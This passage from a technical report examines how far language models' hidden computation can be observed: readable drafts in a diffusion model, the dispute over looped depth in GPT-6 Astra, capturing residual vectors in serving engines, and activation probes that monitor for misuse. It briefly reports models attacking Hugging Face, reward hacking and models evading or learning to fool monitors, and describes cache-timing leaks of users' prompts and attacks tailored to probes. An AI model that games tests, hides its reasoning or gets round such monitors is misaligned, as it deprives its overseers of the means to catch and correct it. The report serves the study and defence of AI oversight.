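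This is good but incomplete evidence for the lower figure. The remaining tokens could carry something else, and the result depends on a design that forces every vector to be a blend of word embeddings. Sheffield and colleagues' rule would probably give the higher figure, because it doesn't count a sum of several embeddings as readable.

Even readable drafts can hide how the model reached its answer. DiffusionGemma was asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer placed before the reasoning, and it first wrote 9. Over the next three revisions, it filled in the reasoning and changed the answer to 8, which is correct. In another test, it had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it, so the digit did not appear in the finished text.

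You also can't rebuild the drafts from the final text, as you can the states of a full-bandwidth transformer. Each revision involves random sampling, so different series of drafts can end in the same words. Studying the drafts requires recording them as they happen or saving the random numbers. On tests of how much a monitor can learn from the finished output, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 scored about the same. Many of those replies spanned several canvases, and DiffusionGemma passes only text from one canvas to the next.

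### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique would make the model reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development told The Information that OpenAI was using "recurrent depth", another name for looping (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

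Ryan Greenblatt wrote that, if true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed to a July incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to find out what happened. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*, Kahn (2026) reported that several experts worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project said other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't.

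Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the computation graph for the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said chain-of-thought monitoring is fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that don't depend on architecture changes. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Pachocki also co-authored "Chain of Thought Monitorability", which asked developers to measure and report how well people can monitor their models.

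Much of the debate concerned details that OpenAI hadn't published.

| Claim about Astra | Basis |
|---|---|
| Its computation depth is at most twice GPT-4's | Pachocki's statement |
| It runs some layers in a loop | One anonymous source; Pachocki neither confirmed nor denied it |
| It uses three or four loops | A guess based on Pachocki's statement |
| Its reasoning is somewhat harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's | OpenAI's system card, as Raschka reports it |
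| Its loops share a cache | Speculation |

The guess about loops comes from *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, which assumes a looped model would start with somewhat fewer layers than GPT-4. Raschka thinks looping is highly likely, but notes that Pachocki's words would also fit a model with twice as many ordinary layers.

Looping happens before each token, and a looped model can still write any number of reasoning tokens, as Raschka points out. Some of the coverage overstated the effect of looping, including Kahn's claim that the final answer is a looped model's only output in natural language. Raschka adds that a larger ordinary model may also write less, because it gets more done per token. The system card linked the drop in monitorability mostly to shorter, less informative reasoning. That could come from looping or from a more capable model, and OpenAI's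 November study names both architecture and better pretraining as causes of stronger reasoning without written steps.

### Is a factor of two small?

If Astra is an ordinary looped model with separate caches, its loops pose no special danger beyond the depth they add. A 32-layer model that loops twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that doesn't loop.

Doubling the depth may still matter a lot. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites experiments on open models in which about 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of tasks a model could do without written reasoning. If the same ratio held here, doubling the layers would make the tasks about six times as long. But the experiments had several confounders, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones. Evading a monitor seems to take more layers. Joey Yudelson estimated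 that a model would need six to eight times as many to double its ability to evade one on SHADE-Arena, a test in which models try to carry out hidden tasks. Geoffrey Irving has asked specialists in circuit complexity about this, and reports that they think a limit on depth gives little protection unless it is very low.

Greenblatt mainly objected that Pachocki's statement describes a current setting. OpenAI might be able to run Astra with many more loops, perhaps after a little extra training, just as Huginn's users can choose between 8 and 64. An ordinary transformer has no such setting, so a looped model with the same depth today could pose different risks later. It is unclear whether large loop counts would be worth the extra compute in a frontier model, and Nanbeige's developers stopped at two loops.

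### The argument about cache sharing

It is also unclear what Pachocki means by "the depth of the computation graph". If he means the number of layers that run for each token, and Astra's loops can share a cache as Huginn's can, the longest hidden chain could still grow with every token. If he means the longest chain that bypasses readable tokens across a whole reply, his statement rules out that growth.

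One critic looked for signs of such a chain by testing how many steps of arithmetic OpenAI's models could do without writing anything. The critic gave each model a long series of updates to a few variables, such as subtracting one from another, and told it to work out each result while reading, then give one final value. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol before its success rate fell to 50%, and seven times as many as GPT-4. On some problems, though, Astra was using statistical shortcuts to guess the result. All the models did worse on new versions designed to prevent this, but Astra still managed about three times as many steps as the others.

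So Astra is unusually good at this kind of hidden calculation. The test is weak evidence for a shared cache, though, because the calculation took place while the model processed the prompt. Programs normally prefill a short prompt in parallel, so the first loop can't receive later loops' results from earlier positions. The shared cache would help only if OpenAI processes the prompt's tokens in sequence. Astra's sevenfold gain over GPT-4 is also close to the sixfold gain that doubling the layers might bring, before counting three years of better training.

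A better test would put the extra tokens in the reply. Astra could write a row of dots before answering problems where each step depends on the one before. If it could then solve longer chains, and the gain kept growing with the number of dots, that would point to a path from late loops back to early ones, because dots can't lengthen the chain an ordinary transformer can solve. OpenAI could settle the question more directly by publishing which loops can read which cache entries. Pachocki has said the company will share more about Astra's architecture.

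## What can be observed in a model that is serving users?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers ran the model themselves and could copy any vector. Once a model serves users, what someone can observe depends on who runs the hardware.

| Who | Text | Residual vectors, keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| User of an API | Their own messages and the reply | None |
| Operator running an open-weight model | All of it, including hidden instructions | All, while they exist |
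| Developer running its own closed model | All of it, within its privacy rules | All, while they exist |
| Outside assessor | Whatever the company agrees to show | Whatever the company agrees to show |

An API lets other programs send requests to a model. A company that builds an app on a rented model also uses the API. It knows the instructions it wrote, but it can't apply a probe or a lens to the model.

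In November 2026 OpenAI announced a programme for outside assessors, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems, working in a secure environment on the company's premises.

### What response times reveal

API users get one signal about the KV cache, because a reply starts sooner if the opening of the request is already cached. When several customers share a cache, a fast reply can indicate that someone else recently sent the same opening. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which attackers used such signals to uncover parts of other users' prompts. The attackers had no access to the weights or the cache entries, and learned only whether a text matched a cached one.

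A provider can prevent this by giving each customer a separate cache, as Microsoft does for each subscription, but replies then take longer to start. In a test by Wu and colleagues on Mistral 7B, the first token of a reply to a 10,000-token prompt took up to 14 times longer without sharing. They propose sharing only the entries for text that a detector considers harmless, such as standard instructions and public documents. In one dataset, users had written only 8.8% of the prompt text. Any private detail that the detector misses can still leak.

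### Why the residual stream is normally lost

A serving engine, such as vLLM or SGLang, is a program that runs a model for many users at once. It reserves much of the chips' memory for the KV cache, which can take tens of gigabytes for one long session, according to *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026). The engine keeps residual vectors only in a temporary workspace, which it reuses as soon as the next layer has updated them.

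Keeping them means paying for storage. The table gives rough figures for a 100,000-token conversation with Gemma 3 4B.

| What the operator saves | Size |
|---|---|
| Token numbers, 4 bytes each | 0.4 MB |
| One layer's residual vector at every position | 0.5 GB |
| KV cache, without entries outside the local windows | 2 GB |
| The 34 residual vectors that feed keys and values, at every position | 17 GB |

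The last row is 170 KB per token, as given earlier, multiplied by 100,000 tokens. It is about eight times the size of the cache required for serving and over 40,000 times the size of the token IDs. Anyone with the weights can usually compute the rest from those IDs.

Larger models need more storage. Goodfire saved the residual stream of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters, over 3 billion tokens. According to its *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, the data for a single layer took up about 33 TB after compression, or about 11 KB per token.

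Besides taking up storage, the vectors are hard to copy and identify because of how an engine runs the model. To keep the chips busy, the engine puts tokens from many conversations into one large matrix, so a copied row isn't labeled with the conversation it came from. The engine also splits long prompts into pieces and processes them in separate passes. If the model is spread over eight chips, each may hold only part of a layer's result until the chips combine their parts. Goodfire had to copy the vectors just after the chips did this, then work out which conversation and position each row came from.

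### Capture now or rerun later?

An operator can copy every vector during generation, save only the vectors from some layers or positions, or log the token IDs and run the text through the model again later.

| Method | When it is faithful | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Capture everything | Always, if each vector is matched to the right token | Storage, and some loss of speed |
| Save selected layers or positions | Always, for the vectors it saves | Questions about the other vectors need a rerun |
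| Log tokens and rerun | If the weights, tokens and cache history are the same, and then only up to rounding | A second run, too late to stop a reply |

Capturing vectors during generation gives the ones the model used, including the effects of any deleted cache entries or added steering vectors. But the copying must not delay generation. In Goodfire's modified version of SGLang, the chip first copies each vector to a reserved area of its own memory, which is fast. One background thread then moves the vector to the computer's main memory, and another sorts the vectors by conversation and writes them to disk.

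Saving residual vectors from selected layers used to require changing the engine's code. According to ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, which promotes a competing tool, vLLM can now save them itself, in files that also contain the token IDs. The feature builds on speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small draft model propose tokens for the large model to check. Some draft models take the large model's residual vectors as input, so vLLM could already pass them on. To save the vectors, vLLM replaces the draft model with a dummy that stores them and computes no attention.

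vLLM's *extract hidden states* warns that the final vectors in these files come without the normalisation that precedes the unembedding, so anyone who wants to use a lens on them has to apply it first.

Rerunning uses the fewest resources if only a few conversations will ever need study. It is also fast because the model can process the whole text as a prompt. Goodfire chose it for its speed, preparing the text first and collecting vectors only during prefill. One machine with eight chips handled 14,000 tokens per second, so ten machines could process all 3 billion tokens in about six hours.

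The log must be complete, including hidden instructions, tool results and private reasoning. It should contain token IDs and not only text, because a model can write a word as two tokens that the tokenizer would turn into one, and rerunning the model on the text would then produce a different set of columns. The operator also needs the same version of the weights, rounded in the same way.

Even with a complete log, an ordinary rerun can give the wrong vectors if the engine deleted or edited cache entries, or if the model uses latent feedback, a cache shared between loops, or text diffusion.

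Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) report a small check of replay in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*. They ran one conversation's tokens through their company's model, Beam, in blocks of 8,192, and two probes classified every passage the same way as before. But the original classifications also came from running recorded text through Beam, so the check shows only that two replays agree on one conversation, not that a replay matches live generation.

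A rerun can also mislead if a different model wrote the text. Some of the conversations used to train these probes came from other models, so Beam's vectors show how Beam processes the words, not what led those models to write them. This had a modest effect on detection. On conversations generated by Beam, a probe trained on Beam's own conversations scored 0.926, and one trained on conversations generated by DeepSeek V4.1 scored 0.897, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

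### What prefix caching hides

Suppose an application opens every conversation with the same 8,000 tokens of instructions, and a user adds 200. With prefix caching on, the engine loads the keys and values for the first 8,000 positions and runs the model only on the other 200. A tool that captures residual vectors during this request gets none for the instructions, because the model didn't compute them this time.

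LMCache is a program that stores and reuses caches for serving engines. *Hidden states*, part of its documentation, describes a function that takes the token numbers of the whole text but lets the engine supply only the newly computed vectors, along with the position where they begin.

The gap can cover most of a conversation. An AI agent that uses tools may resend its entire history after every step, so nearly all of each request repeats earlier text. When Alfano and colleagues used other companies' models to classify successive passages of long conversations, 86.4% of the input to Kimi K3 and 82.8% of the input to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came from the cache.

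The operator can get the missing residual vectors by running the prefix again with caching off, or by saving them the first time. vLLM supports saving by treating residual vectors as extra cache entries. It reserves memory for them in dummy attention layers and manages them in the same blocks as keys and values, so both are available to a later request with the same prefix. LMCache keeps a separate store of residual vectors, indexed by the same token prefixes as the KV cache. In both systems, saving must be switched on before the first request. Otherwise the operator may have only the keys and values for those positions, which can still be read with the methods for keys and values.

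A live monitor has the same problem if it carries information forward from earlier tokens. Alfano and colleagues' probe updates a summary of the conversation at each token, so it can't start correctly at position 8,001 with an empty summary. They left prefix caching on in their speed tests and gave the probe up to 64 GB of storage for its own state.

### Probes as live monitors

A live probe avoids most of the storage because it reads each vector as the model computes it and can keep only a score. Developers mainly use such probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. The usual alternative is to have a second language model read every conversation, which can double the computation if that model is as large as the first.

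*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind has put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's design. Alfano and colleagues at Reflection AI published their design in November and measured its speed on a benchmark workload.

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | Reflection AI |
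|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Cyber misuse in prompts | Help with weapons of mass destruction | Cyber misuse in prompts and replies |
| Probe | Small network, highest score over short windows | Linear, averaged over neighbouring tokens | Small recurrent network on one layer |
| Second stage | Gemini 2.5 Flash, for about 8% of cases | A separate classifier combined with a probe | None |
| Cost | Probe alone: under 1/10,000 of a language-model classifier | Whole system: 1/40 of an earlier Anthropic classifier | 0.6 to 4.8% of output speed at 64 users |
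| False alarms or flags | Error similar to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 0.05% of production traffic flagged | 0.56% of harmless coding sessions flagged |

The groups tested different kinds of text, so their error figures aren't comparable. Anthropic's 0.05% is the share of conversations flagged in a trial in which the system scored real traffic without blocking anything. Some of those conversations may have been harmful, so the figure isn't a false alarm rate. Anthropic's 2025 system, which had no probes, had refused 0.38%.

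Long conversations are hard for a simple probe. If 20 harmful tokens appear in a text of 100,000, they make up 0.02% of the average score and hardly change it. Kramár and colleagues therefore tried a design that keeps only the highest value from each of several detectors:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_{j}\,\left(v_h \cdot y_j\right)$$

Here $y_j$ is the residual vector at position $j$ after a small MLP, and each $v_h$ is a trained direction. Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, so probes trained on short texts still did well on long ones. This mattered because training on long texts cost over ten times as much. But every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. Averaging over a few neighbouring tokens reduces this risk, because one odd token can't trigger the probe by itself. Anthropic's probe does this, and the Gemini team's selected probe takes the highest average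 over windows of ten tokens.

Reflection AI's probe has about 350,000 trained parameters and reads the input to layer 26 of Beam. It compresses each vector from 5,120 numbers to 64 and uses those 64 to update a memory of 128 numbers. It was trained on over a million passages that a language model had labelled as harmful or harmless. Its threshold was set to flag at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. On new conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages and flagged 5.44% of harmless conversations. A probe without memory detected 83.3% of harmful passages and flagged slightly fewer harmless conversations.

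Kimi K3, which read the text with a prompt describing the rules, detected 72.7%. This doesn't show that activations reveal more than text, because the probe was trained specifically for this task, on labels made by the same procedure that graded it, and Kimi K3 was not. On a separate test of single requests, Kimi K3 and two other language models did better than the probe when few false alarms were allowed.

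A monitor must also react early enough to prevent harm. In 1,865 of 2,828 harmful conversations, the probe first alerted before or during the first harmful passage. It alerted only afterward in 795 and never in 168.

The probe needs about 690,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 46 billion for Beam's 23 billion active parameters. It can still slow the service, because the engine has to schedule it and the test setup held each token until its score arrived. With 64 simultaneous users and no extra hardware, output speed fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe ran on its own chip, output speed fell by 0.6%.

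Even a low false alarm rate can be too high for a probe to block conversations on its own. Suppose one in 10,000 coding sessions is harmful. At a false alarm rate of 0.56%, the probe would flag about 56 harmless sessions for each harmful one. Google DeepMind and Anthropic therefore pass doubtful cases to a more expensive classifier. The Gemini version uses the probe's result when the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars are wide.

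Attackers can also adapt. Kramár and colleagues found that their methods didn't significantly reduce the success of attacks tailored to the monitor. Cunningham and colleagues had better results. In over 1,700 hours of trying to break their whole system, testers found no single method that made it answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Reflection AI's probe reduced the share of recorded attacks that succeeded unflagged from 8.27% to 0.56%, but the attacker never received feedback from the probe, so it couldn't learn to avoid it.

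Developers have also begun to monitor the model's own conduct. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, followed by a model that reviews cases, an agent that investigates them and a human response. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect in real time when a model games a test instead of doing the task. A model might learn to keep a probe's score low, particularly if a developer uses the score in training. Alfano and colleagues leave open whether their probe would catch a model that tries to evade it.
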